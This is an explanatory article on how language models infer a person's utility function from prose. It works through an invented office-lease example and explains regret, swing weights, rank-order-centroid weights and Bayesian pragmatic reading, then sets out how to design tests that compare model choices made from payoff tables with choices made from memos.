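# How well language models infer a person's utility function from prose

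## Payoff tables, memos and utility functions

Inferring a utility function from prose means using what people write about their priorities to work out how good or bad each possible outcome would be for them. The task has become common because people now hand decisions to large language models, mostly in ordinary sentences. For example, a manager looking for an office types a paragraph about what matters and leaves the model to compare the offers. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how to train models to protect the people they act for, includes a typical standing instruction to select the option that best serves the user's "stated goals, preferences, and constraints". A model can follow this instruction only if the user's statement contains enough information to choose between the options.

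Economists call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent makes decisions the *principal*. They usually worry that the agent has aims of its own. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a different problem, in which the agent is willing to help but the principal cannot fully put their preferences into words. They imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have paid something to avoid the wait, but the request mentioned only price. Longer requests help up to a point, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that no principal can specify in advance what they would want in every unforeseen decision. The model therefore needs a rule that also covers options the principal has not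 yet seen.

### The additive utility function

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the principal prefers. No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), a textbook chapter on how analysts draw out people's preferences, gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. Tea would need a higher number than itself, which is impossible. If a person can rank any two options on a list and the rankings never run in a circle, a utility function exists.

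Most decisions turn on several features at once. An *attribute* is one feature of an outcome that the principal cares about, such as rent or delay, and the standard utility function for these decisions adds up a contribution from each:

U(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an outcome and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The function vᵢ turns that level into a value from 0, for the worst level in a stated range, to 1, for the best. The *weight* wᵢ is the utility the principal gains when attribute i moves from its worst level to its best and nothing else changes. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, credits the first complete account of the method to a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa. Civil servants still use the method to compare policy options.

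An attribute's weight depends on how much the options differ on it. In the manual's example, a fictional family, the Joneses, is choosing a toaster. Fred Jones says he cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts more evenly than average, so the remaining difference hardly matters. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100, half as many as it gives a £12 difference in price. This is consistent with what Fred said, because he was talking about the importance of evenness in general, whereas a weight measures what a particular improvement is worth. Someone who writes "safety matters most" in a set of instructions may mean either.

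Morton elicits weights directly by asking people to imagine a house that is the worst on every attribute and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one attribute at a time. The order in which they choose the improvements ranks the weights. They then say how much they like the second improvement as a fraction of the first.

### An office lease

The following example is invented. A firm must choose an office lease and cares about three attributes: the monthly rent, the delay before it can move in, and whether the lease has a break clause, which would let the firm leave early. Its true utility function, written out as a *payoff table*, looks like this:

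| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $12,000 | $8,000 | 50 |
| Delay before moving in | 6 months | none | 30 |
| Break clause | absent | present | 20 |

Value rises in a straight line from the worst level to the best, so a rent of $10,000 gets 25 of the 50 points. The weights sum to 100, so a perfect lease scores 100 and the worst one scores 0.

The weights also set exchange rates between rent and the other attributes. Fifty points cover a $4,000 range in monthly rent, so one point is worth $80. Each month of delay takes five points off the score, so the firm would pay $400 more in monthly rent to move in a month sooner. It would pay $1,600 more for a break clause.

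A *memo* is any prose in which a principal describes priorities without giving these numbers. The firm's memo reads, "Rent matters most. We also need to move soon, and a break clause would help." All of this is true. Researchers have built the same contrast between numbers and prose into experiments. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play parents, school principals and officials in a dispute over school start times. Each character had a hidden utility function with three components, valued from 0 to 1, and weights that summed to 1. The characters had to talk as people do, so a parent who wanted a later start was supposed to say something like "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family" rather than ask for a larger parameter.

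Suppose a firm is choosing among three leases, and a reader of its memo guesses that it weights rent at 70, delay at 20 and the break clause at 10.

| Option | Rent | Delay | Break clause | Utility, true weights | Utility, guessed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | 6 months | absent | 50 | 70 |
| B | $10,000 | 1 month | present | 70 | 61.7 |
| C | $9,000 | 3 months | absent | 52.5 | 62.5 |

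The reader has the order of priorities right but still picks A, the lease the firm likes least. *Regret* measures this mistake as the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the chosen one, both taken from the principal's true utility function. B is worth 70 to the firm and A is worth 50, so the regret is 20 points, or $1,600 a month at $80 a point. The firm would be as happy with B at $11,600 as with A at $8,000.

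The trade-offs in the guessed weights are wrong. They imply that the firm would pay only about $190 more in monthly rent to move in a month sooner, and about $570 more for the break clause. Those low values make A's low rent look like a good deal.

A wrong guess does not always lead to a worse choice. If the reader had guessed 60, 25 and 15, B would have scored 65.8, ahead of A on 60 and C on 57.5, and the regret would have been zero. Regret depends on whether the error changes the winner and, if it does, how far apart the options are under the true weights. The British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) contains an illustrative table in which a fairly small shift in the weights changes the winner. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 on four criteria, one option beats its rival by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and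 10, it loses by 82.5 to 83, although the two heaviest criteria keep their order. If the original weights are the true ones, a reader who uses the revised set incurs a regret of 6.5 points. If the reverse is true, the regret is only half a point.

Regret is the difference between two scores, which suits this scale because zero is only the worst lease in the stated range. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns that an option with twice the score of another is not twice as good, so it would be a mistake to call B 40% better than A.

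### What the sum takes for granted

Adding up separate contributions is valid only if the firm's trade-off between any two attributes stays the same whatever the level of the third. For example, the firm must be willing to pay the same $400 to save a month of delay whether or not the lease has a break clause. Decision analysts call this condition *preferential independence*. The Government Analysis Function suggests that one sign it has failed is that people refuse to compare two things because "it depends" on something else.

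Morton gives the example of a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. The buyer really wants somewhere to exercise, so scoring houses on that instead solves the problem. Some preferences can't be expressed by adding scores, however. Health economists multiply length of life by quality of life, because good health has no value if it lasts for no time. If the firm had written that it wanted a break clause only when the rent was above $10,000, no set of three weights could have expressed that preference.

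The sum also allows strength on one attribute to make up for weakness on another. A firm that says it *must* have a break clause is stating a requirement, not a large weight, and in a memo one verb may be all that distinguishes a requirement from a preference. The Government Analysis Function's remedy is to set minimum levels and remove the options that miss them before scoring.

Each vᵢ in the lease example is linear to keep the arithmetic simple, but real preferences are often nonlinear. Morton's house buyer minds a rise from £180,000 to £220,000 much more than a rise from £120,000 to £160,000. For two of their three components, Drossman and colleagues used a step function that gave full value when a schedule met the character's threshold and none when it missed.

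Morton uses "value" for functions that describe sure outcomes and "utility" for functions that analysts build from people's choices between gambles. Utility functions therefore also capture how much someone dislikes risk. Every outcome in the lease example is certain, so one function is enough.

### From preferences to a decision

The lease the firm ends up with depends on four things in sequence, any of which can go wrong: the firm's preferences, the prose it writes, the model's estimate of the utility function, and the decision the model makes with that estimate.

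The principal may not have settled their preferences before writing. Drossman and colleagues based their setting on a real project in San Francisco, where people often found out which trade-offs they would accept only after seeing a concrete schedule. A parent might not think about crowded start times until a proposal put many schools in the same slot. If nobody at the firm has ever asked how much rent a month's delay is worth, no reader can recover the $400 figure because it does not exist yet.

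People can have settled preferences and still not fully convey them in prose. The firm's memo is honest and clear, but it ranks the firm's priorities without giving amounts, so several sets of weights fit it. People leave such gaps even when they have the numbers in front of them. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a flight-booking game and gave one member of each pair a hidden list of weights on eight flight features. That player had to describe the flight they wanted so that the other could book it. Some tried to describe as much of the list as they could, but their trade-offs between features were still ambiguous.

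Other memos fail because the principal writes them badly. Ellis and Huang asked people to choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. People's instructions predicted their later choices less well than their earlier choices did. Instructions written by an AI in the same setting did about as well as the earlier choices, so prose could convey the relevant information, but people had trouble writing it.

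At the third link, the model may misread a clear memo. Suppose it takes "a break clause would help" to mean that the firm insists on one. It rules out A and C and recommends B, the only lease with a break clause. B also happens to be the best lease, so the regret is zero despite the misreading. A single good decision is therefore weak evidence of a good estimate, and Lin and colleagues checked the weights their own system inferred against 1,000 new sets of flights.

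The model may also read the memo perfectly and then decide badly. It might make an arithmetic error, default to the lowest rent, or wrongly predict what an option will lead to. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how an agent values outcomes from how it values actions, since the value of an action depends on what the agent expects to follow from it. If the model has the firm's exact weights but predicts a delay of six months where B's landlord says one, B scores 45 and the model picks C. If the landlord was telling the truth, the regret is 17.5 points, nearly as much as from the bad guess at the weights.

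## What a memo settles and what it leaves open

The firm in the lease example wrote, "Rent matters most. We also need to move soon, and a break clause would help." Its true weights are 50, 30 and 20, but a firm with weights of 80, 15 and 5 could have written the same memo. How far a reader can narrow down the weights depends on the kinds of statement the firm makes.

### What each kind of statement fixes

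| Statement | Example | Effect on the weights | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "Rent matters most" | Puts them in order | How far apart they are |
| Trade-off | "We would pay $400 more a month to move in a month sooner" | Ties two of them together | The weight on everything else |
| Threshold | "No later than June" | None, but it removes options | The value of moving before June |
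| Intensity word | "Rent matters far more than the rest" | Widens a gap | By how much |
| Silence | No mention of parking | None, if read literally | Whether the firm cares about parking |

A reader can learn the most about the weights from a trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as the amount a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. In the firm's payoff table, $400 is a tenth of the rent range and a month is a sixth of the delay range, so they are worth a tenth of the weight on rent and a sixth of the weight on delay. If the firm thinks these are equal, delay must have 0.6 times the weight of rent, a ratio of 30 to 50. But someone who would pay $400 to avoid a month's delay might also pay $450, so a careful reader treats 0.6 as a minimum.

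Trade-offs can also change with the size of the purchase. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, asked people how much extra they would pay to buy something at a shop closer to home. Their answers implied that an hour of travel was worth about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television. The firm's $400 figure may therefore not apply to an office that costs three times as much.

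If June is three months away, "no later than June" eliminates lease A, which isn't free for six months. B is ready in April and C in June, but the firm has not said what those two months are worth, so the choice between them is still open. Intensity words such as "far more" have no agreed numerical meaning. One manager might use the phrase for a ratio of two to one, and another might save it for ten to one.

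Omissions are the hardest part of a memo to interpret. A firm that never mentions parking may not care about it, may have forgotten it, or may know that every office on its list has some. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington didn't mention layovers but turned out to care a good deal about them.

### Why importance needs a range

Rent has a weight of 50 in the payoff table because it varies by $4,000 and each $80 is worth one point. Suppose the offers on the market now all cost between $9,800 and $10,200. The firm's tastes have not changed, but the $400 range is worth only 5 points, while delay and the break clause still have weights of 30 and 20. Rescaled to sum to 100, the weights are about 9 for rent, 55 for delay and 36 for the break clause. Rent now has the smallest weight, although the firm could still sincerely say that rent matters most.

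Decision analysts call the weights in the payoff table *swing weights*, as opposed to *importance weights*, which reflect general judgements like Fred Jones's about even toasting. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the rule for adjusting a weight when the range changes and value rises in a straight line. The weight is multiplied by the new range divided by the old one, and then all the weights are rescaled to their previous total.

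In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price 70% of the weight and divides the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores price from 0 to 10 across that $200 range without correcting the weights, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points. The most expensive, an Accord, scores 3, even though it beats the Cavalier on everything except price. After the correction, price has about 18% of the weight and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

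People rarely adjust their weights enough when an attribute's range changes. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, had people weigh attributes of a job, such as salary and vacation days. When the range of vacation days doubled, the weight people gave it directly barely changed. They adjusted more when they compared the two swings or stated a trade-off. Monat reports these results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct weights scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* was 0.34. Even with an index of 0.62, Monat's car buyer would still wrongly choose the Cavalier, by 5.07 to 4.94. Keeney, who wrote the standard account of the method with Howard Raiffa, called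 this neglect of range "the most common critical mistake".

Keeping the same importance weights when the range of options changes may be less of a mistake than it looks. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise it when a few options change. Monat agrees, and argues that analysts should ask people for the best and worst levels they can imagine rather than use the best and worst on the shortlist. On this view, "rent matters most" is a statement about office rents in general, and the reader has to adjust it for the offers at hand. But the evidence is mixed, since Monat also describes an experiment by Goldstein in which graduate students choosing apartments did change their weights as the range of rents changed. A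 reader who doesn't know which range the firm had in mind can't confidently convert its ranking into weights.

### The weights a ranking allows

Suppose the firm did mean the ranges in its payoff table, and that "need" puts delay ahead of a break clause that "would help". Write w₁ for the weight on rent, w₂ for delay and w₃ for the break clause, and let them sum to 1. The ranking then requires w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃. The weights that satisfy it form a triangle with these corners:

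- (1, 0, 0), where only rent counts
- (1/2, 1/2, 0), where rent and delay count equally
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three count equally

Every point in the triangle is a utility function that fits the ranking. Lease A has the best rent and the worst of everything else, so it scores w₁. Lease B scores 0.5w₁ + 0.833w₂ + w₃. A therefore beats B when

0.5w₁ > 0.833w₂ + w₃

With weights of 70, 20 and 10, A's lower rent is worth 35, while moving in five months sooner and having a break clause under B are worth about 27 together, so A wins. With the true weights, B wins by 45 to 25. Both sets of weights rank the three factors correctly, so knowing the ranking isn't enough to choose between the leases.

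A reader who considers every point in the triangle equally likely can use its centre, which is the average of the corners:

- w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611
- w₂ = (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.278
- w₃ = (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.111

These are the *rank-order-centroid weights*. With them, B scores 64.8 points, A 61.1 and C 59.7, so B comes out best, whereas A came out best with the guess of 70, 20 and 10. B is the best lease in 59% of the triangle's area, A in 38% and C in 3%.

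Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, tested the method on simulated decisions. They drew the true weights uniformly from all those that fit a ranking and checked how often the centroid weights identified the best option. With three attributes and three options, the centroid weights did so 90% of the time, against 73% for equal weights, which ignore the ranking. With fifteen options, the centroid weights' success rate fell to 79%. A ranking therefore helps, but any reader who knows only the ranking will still make a fair number of mistakes.

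Those figures assume that real weights are spread evenly over the triangle. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions, and the centroid did relatively poorly. The *sum reciprocal* formula came closest on average. For three attributes it gives about 52, 30 and 17, which suggests that people tend to weight their priorities more evenly than the centroid implies.

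One more sentence from the firm can shrink the triangle considerably. If the firm adds that it would pay $400 more a month to move in a month sooner, A can no longer beat B, and C can beat B by at most 3.1 points. At $500, neither A nor C could beat B. A June deadline helps less, because it removes A but still leaves C better than B in 35% of the triangle.

An intensity word can change the choice. If the firm writes that rent matters far more than the rest, and the reader takes this to mean at least twice as much as delay, the centre moves to about 72, 19 and 8, and A wins. Information about the strength of a preference is still valuable when the principal can give it reliably. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* found that methods using it outperformed those using rankings alone.

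### Reading a memo as evidence

A reader who knows something about firms, or about how people write, can do better than treat every compatible utility function as equally likely. Bayes' rule describes how to combine this knowledge with the memo:

P(U | memo) ∝ P(memo | U) P(U)

P(U) is the *prior*, the probability of a utility function before the reader saw the memo. P(memo | U) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a firm with that utility function would write this memo. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, P(U | memo). The reader then picks the option with the highest average utility under the posterior. If utility is additive and the value scales are known, this is the option that scores highest using the average weights. The rank-order centroid is a special case in which the prior makes every set of weights equally probable and the likelihood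 is the same for every firm consistent with the memo.

A poor prior can lead a model to infer the wrong utility function. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option unless developers train them otherwise. In the lease example, that assumption leads to A.

The likelihood matters just as much. Suppose the reader has narrowed the firm's weights to two equally probable sets: 50, 30 and 20, or 80, 15 and 5. "Rent matters most" is true of both, but a firm with a weight of 80 on rent might well have written "Rent is nearly everything". If a firm with the second set would write "Rent matters most" only one time in four, and a firm with the first set would always write it, then reading it makes the first set four times as probable as the second.

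| Average taken over | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 50, 30, 20 only | 50 | 70 | 52.5 |
| Weights 80, 15, 5 only | 80 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| Both, equally probable | 65 | 63.8 | 60 |
| Both, at 80% and 20% | 56 | 67.5 | 55.5 |

A reader who checks only whether the memo is true picks A, while one who also asks why the firm didn't use stronger words picks B. Linguists call the second kind of reading *pragmatic inference*, which people do all the time. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. Her listener concludes that she didn't eat them all, because she would have said so if she had.

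### Words chosen for the options in view

What people say also depends on the options available. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who wants the blue circle can say "blue" or "circle", but only "circle" identifies it, so the model speaker is twice as likely to say "circle". A listener who hears "blue" should therefore give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. If the green square were a green circle, "circle" would no longer identify the blue circle, and these probabilities would change.

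Lin and colleagues applied this reasoning to preferences in their flight-booking game. In each round, both players saw three flights. The player with the hidden weights described the one they wanted in the first round, and in later rounds the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20, which gave players a reason to write descriptions that would still be useful later. They produced 2,568 descriptions over 813 games. A description such as "anything but american" gives the assistant a preference it can use again, while "i like the flight that is $64" identifies one flight and conveys little else.

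The researchers' model assumes that speakers mix these two aims:

P(words | weights, flights) = αP_action + (1 − α)P_reward

P_action is the probability of the words if the speaker only wants the listener to pick the right flight from the three on offer. P_reward is their probability if the speaker is describing their preferences in general. The researchers set α to 0.5 and used Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the words. Suppose a player asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive. The choice alone could mean that the player likes JetBlue or that they like expensive flights. The wording makes JetBlue the better explanation, because the player could have asked for "the expensive flight".

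Lin and colleagues tested each estimate by counting how often it picked the right flight from new sets of three. Their full model was right 59.1% of the time, a 12% relative gain over the 52.8% for a version that used only the flight each description pointed to. Most of this gain came from treating the words as evidence about preferences, since a version that did only that reached 57.8%. Modelling how speakers choose their words also mattered, as versions that went directly from words to weights were five or six percentage points less accurate than the full model.

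The absolute score doesn't show what today's models can do, because the researchers built theirs on BERT, a small and much older language model. A hypothetical assistant that knew four of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the other four would have scored 64.7%, so even exact knowledge of part of a utility function still leads to many wrong choices. It can also be unclear why a person mentions a feature. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify the flight.

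Sumers and colleagues studied that ambiguity by asking 99 people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. Some tourists would visit one patch and others several. With one patch, people mostly said which mushroom to take. With more, they usually described what made mushrooms good or bad. The researchers then scored simulated listeners by the average value of the mushrooms each would pick in future patches. A listener that took the advice literally scored 0.79, and one that used the wording to infer how widely the advice applied scored 0.94. A listener that always assumed the advice was for the current patch scored only 0.83, so misjudging what the speaker meant the advice to cover loses much of the benefit. The same problem arises if the firm writes "take the one with the break clause" while looking at leases A, B and C, because it may value break clauses highly or may just be using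 the clause to identify B.

More recent systems use a language model to estimate the likelihood. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for robots that learn from verbal and physical corrections, uses two off-the-shelf language models to work out which preferences a remark is about and how they should change. It then combines their output with the physical correction in a Bayesian update.

### The ideal reader

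An *ideal reader* draws every justified inference from a memo and no others. It has the right prior, knows how people with each utility function tend to write, and makes no errors of arithmetic. It still has some regret, because the memo does not contain everything it needs. Averaged over everyone who might have written the memo, that regret is

E[max U(x)] − max E[U(x)]

The first term is the average utility of someone who knows each firm's true weights and picks the best lease for each. The second is the highest average utility of any single lease. If all the ranked weights in the triangle are equally probable, the ideal reader picks B and has an average regret of 6.6 points. A reader who picks A has an average regret of 10.4 points, of which only about 3.7 could have been avoided by picking B.

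A careless reader sometimes chooses better than the ideal reader. If the firm's weights are 80, 15 and 5, the ideal reader's choice of B has a regret of 22.5 points, while a careless reader who picks A has no regret. A fair comparison therefore needs many memos, or at least many utility functions consistent with the same memo.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) calculates this kind of limit for a simpler version of the flight task. The assistant saw which flights a simulated user chose instead of reading a description. There were only 624 possible users, all equally likely, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule exactly. Their ideal assistant picked the right flight from a new set 58% of the time after seeing one choice and 81% of the time after seeing five. Scoring a language model against 100% on this task would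 therefore penalize it for errors that no assistant could avoid.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often models agreed with the ideal assistant. A model trained to copy the assistant's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time on interactions outside its training data. The same model trained on users' true choices agreed only 69% of the time. Qiu and colleagues had found that training models to copy the ideal assistant also made them better at predicting users' true choices, even though the assistant was often wrong.

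The ideal reader's regret is harder to find with prose because nobody has an exact formula for the probability that a firm with given weights will write a given memo. Lin and colleagues had to estimate theirs from examples. If a manager leaves out something they could easily have said, even an ideal reader will have more regret, and the only remedy is to ask the manager.

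## Building a test that compares a table with a memo

Even an ideal reader has some regret with the firm's memo, so a model's regret is hard to judge on its own. A tester also needs to know how the model does on the same decision when it has the numbers. The difference between the two results is the *table-memo gap*. Measuring it takes six steps:

1. Choose the attributes, their ranges and a utility function.
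2. Write the function out as a payoff table and describe it in a memo.
3. Draw up several sets of options.
4. Give the model the table in one session and the memo in another, with the same options and instructions in both.
5. Score both choices with the utility function from step 1.
6. Repeat with many utility functions and average the differences.

If the tester draws weights at random, many of the resulting utility functions may rank the same option first. Drossman and colleagues avoided this by starting with school schedules that each balanced the district's aims differently, then building a utility function for each schedule that made it the best choice. This gave them 109 functions with different best schedules.

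No option should be best on every attribute. If one lease were the cheapest, the soonest available and the only one with a break clause, a model could pick it without reading the memo. Leases A, B and C are better options because several sets of weights fit the memo, and the best lease depends on which weights are the true ones.

Keeping the instructions constant is difficult because the payoff table contains facts that a memo might omit. The table shows that rents run from $8,000 to $12,000 and that value rises in a straight line. If the memo leaves this out, part of the gap between the two results will come from missing information that the tester could have supplied in a sentence. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) also told models that they could trust the payoffs in their tables, and a memo would need a similar assurance.

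Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran something close to a paired test with seven negotiation games. In one version, the agent's prompt contained its user's payoffs. In the other, the agent had to learn about them by talking to a simulated user. But the simulated user also suggested opening offers and approved the final deal, so any difference could have come from this help rather than from the switch from numbers to words. The researchers therefore added a version in which the agent had both the payoffs and the simulated user, and it earned about as much as the agent that had only the user.

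### A ladder of conditions

Unlike a payoff table, an ordinary memo is written in sentences, has no numbers, and leaves out how much each priority matters. Intermediate conditions that make only some of these changes can show which ones worsen the model's performance.

| Condition | What the model reads | What an ideal reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | The firm's payoff table | All three weights |
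| Weights in a sentence | "Out of 100 points, rent is worth 50, delay 30 and a break clause 20" | All three weights |
| Explicit trade-offs | "We would pay at most $400 more a month to move in a month sooner, and at most $1,600 more for a break clause" | All three weights |
| Ranking only | "Rent comes first, then delay, then the break clause" | Their order |
| Ordinary prose | "Rent matters most. We also need to move soon, and a break clause would help" | Their order, if "need" outranks "would help" |

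An ideal reader has zero regret in the top three conditions, so any regret a model has there comes from its own errors. If it does well with the table but badly with the sentence, the format is the problem. If it does badly only with the trade-offs, it probably can't convert exchange rates into weights.

The ranking is the first condition that doesn't determine the weights, so the ideal reader's average regret rises from zero to 6.6 points if the tester draws the weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking. The tester should also tell the model how the weights were drawn, or use weights like those of real firms. Otherwise a model with sensible expectations about firms could lose points for not guessing the tester's method.

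Only the change from a ranking to ordinary prose tests how well the model interprets everyday language. Regret won't necessarily rise with that change, because prose can convey more than a ranking. A firm that writes "rent matters far more than the rest" conveys that the difference in importance is large, as well as which factor comes first.

Drossman and colleagues built two conditions of this kind. They gave the same utility function and character description to a "precise" speaker and a "vague" one. The precise speaker could set targets, such as no more than 2,100 students starting at the same time. The vague speaker avoided numbers and firm requirements, and hedged requests with phrases like "if it doesn't raise costs too much".

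### Where the memos come from

Templates give the tester the most control. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a study of how to put inferred preferences into language, simulated people with known weights and sorted each weight into one of five categories. A tester could attach a fixed phrase to each category, such as "matters a great deal" or "makes no difference". The tester would then know which utility functions produce which memo, so they could calculate the ideal reader's regret exactly. But few people write this way, and a model might succeed by spotting the pattern in the phrases.

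Language models can cheaply write more natural memos from known weights. Drossman and colleagues combined their 109 functions with two speaking styles and two kinds of feedback to create 436 characters. Nearly 3,500 conversations cost about $800. In most of them, however, GPT-4.1 played both the person and the assistant, and a model may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a person's. Pan and colleagues repeated two of their games with three different models as the user, which is a good way to check for this.

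A model may also leave out information the tester wanted to keep. In one of Pan and colleagues' games, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Food was worth 4 points to the simulated user, water 3 and firewood 5. The user told the agent to put firewood first "most strongly", then food, and to treat water as the best concession. The agent received a ranking and an intensity word but not the point values, though the tester might have thought the message described the full payoffs.

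Lin and colleagues assigned payoffs to the people who played their flight-booking game. This produces human language while the tester still knows the right answer, but it is slower and more expensive than using a model, and the writers are describing preferences they don't have. Someone given a list of weights may just describe the list, and is less likely to talk about the office than a manager who needs one.

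The most realistic memos come from people writing about their own preferences, but then nobody knows the true utility function. Ellis and Huang gave each person's 13 earlier choices between lotteries to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the person's instructions to another, then scored each copy by its match rate, the share of the person's later choices it got right. They could not calculate regret because they didn't know how much better one lottery was than another for that person. People are also inconsistent, so even a model that understood someone's preferences perfectly might not match all of their choices.

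### Checking the memos

A memo that states the weights gives the model the same information as a payoff table. A search for digits will catch most of these leaks, but it will miss phrases like "half of this decision comes down to rent". In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to check whether models in a negotiation had revealed their secret scores, and a tester could use a similar judge to check memos.

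The software can leak numbers too. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study and traced most of the leaks in its runs to the code. When a model left out the tags around its public answer, the program showed the model's private notes to the other players. The equivalent mistake in a paired test would be to leave the payoff table in the conversation history when the model reads the memo.

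Testers also need to know which utility functions each memo fits. They can show independent readers the memo with several payoff tables, including the true one, and ask which tables could belong to the writer. If the readers accept several, the memo is ambiguous. Testers can still use it, since real memos are ambiguous, but they have to account for the ambiguity when they calculate the ideal reader's regret. If the readers reject the true table, the memo misdescribes the firm, and errors that come from relying on it shouldn't count against the model.

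Details about the writer can also influence the model's choice. If the memo begins "We're a small start-up", a model may infer that the firm wants a break clause, whatever the rest of the memo says. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that they treated identity as far more predictive of attitudes than it is among real people. Drossman and colleagues assigned roles such as parent or principal at random, so a role carried no information about the character's weights, but a model could still have acted on it. The tester can check for this by changing only "start-up" to "law firm". If the recommended lease changes, the model is relying on a stereotype.

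Simple rules provide a useful baseline. A few lines of code can choose the cheapest lease, weight everything equally or apply the rank-order-centroid weights. A model that can't beat the centroid weights is probably getting nothing from the memo beyond the ranking. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that its models did not beat simple statistical predictors of individual answers, which would have been easy to miss without the comparison. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) compares its methods with the exact best result in small games and, in games too large to solve, with the result the players would get without negotiating.

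Human readers provide a baseline for the parts of a memo that no formula covers. They should get the same memos, options and instructions as the model, plus a reward for low regret. If careful people do no better than the model, the memo may be the main source of error, although people and models could also make the same mistake.

### What to ask for and how to score it

Once the model has read the memo, the tester can ask it for the weights, for choices between pairs of options, or for a final decision. The weights are the most direct evidence of how it understood the memo, but it may not use the same weights when it chooses. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the numerical answers they studied, such as how much a person would pay for an item.

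Pairwise choices are easy for people to make, so they suit comparisons with human participants. But each one contains little information, because choosing B over A doesn't show how much better B is. The principal needs a final decision, but a bad one could come from misreading the memo or from poor arithmetic. Testers who want pairwise choices, a final decision and a set of weights should collect them in separate sessions, since writing down the weights may change what the model does next.

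Each kind of answer has its own measures:

- *Weight error* adds up the differences between the estimated and true weights.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of the weights, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- *Match rate* is the share of the principal's choices that the model predicts correctly.
- *Regret* is the utility that the principal loses through the model's choice.

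They can disagree completely. The table below applies four guesses at the weights to leases A, B and C. The true weights are 50, 30 and 20. The match rate covers the three possible pairs of leases.

| Guessed weights | Weight error | Rank correlation | Match rate | Lease chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 40 | 1 | 0 of 3 | A | 20 |
| 60, 25, 15 | 20 | 1 | 2 of 3 | B | 0 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | B | 0 |
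| 20, 30, 50 | 60 | −1 | 3 of 3 | B | 0 |

Weights of 70, 20 and 10 have a perfect rank correlation with the firm's, but they put the leases in exactly the wrong order (A, C, B), so the model picks the worst one. The guess of 20, 30 and 50 reverses the firm's priorities, yet it ranks every pair of leases correctly. That is partly luck, because the guess overweights only the break clause, and B is the only lease that has one. The same weights could lead to very bad choices with other leases, so a fair test needs many sets of options.

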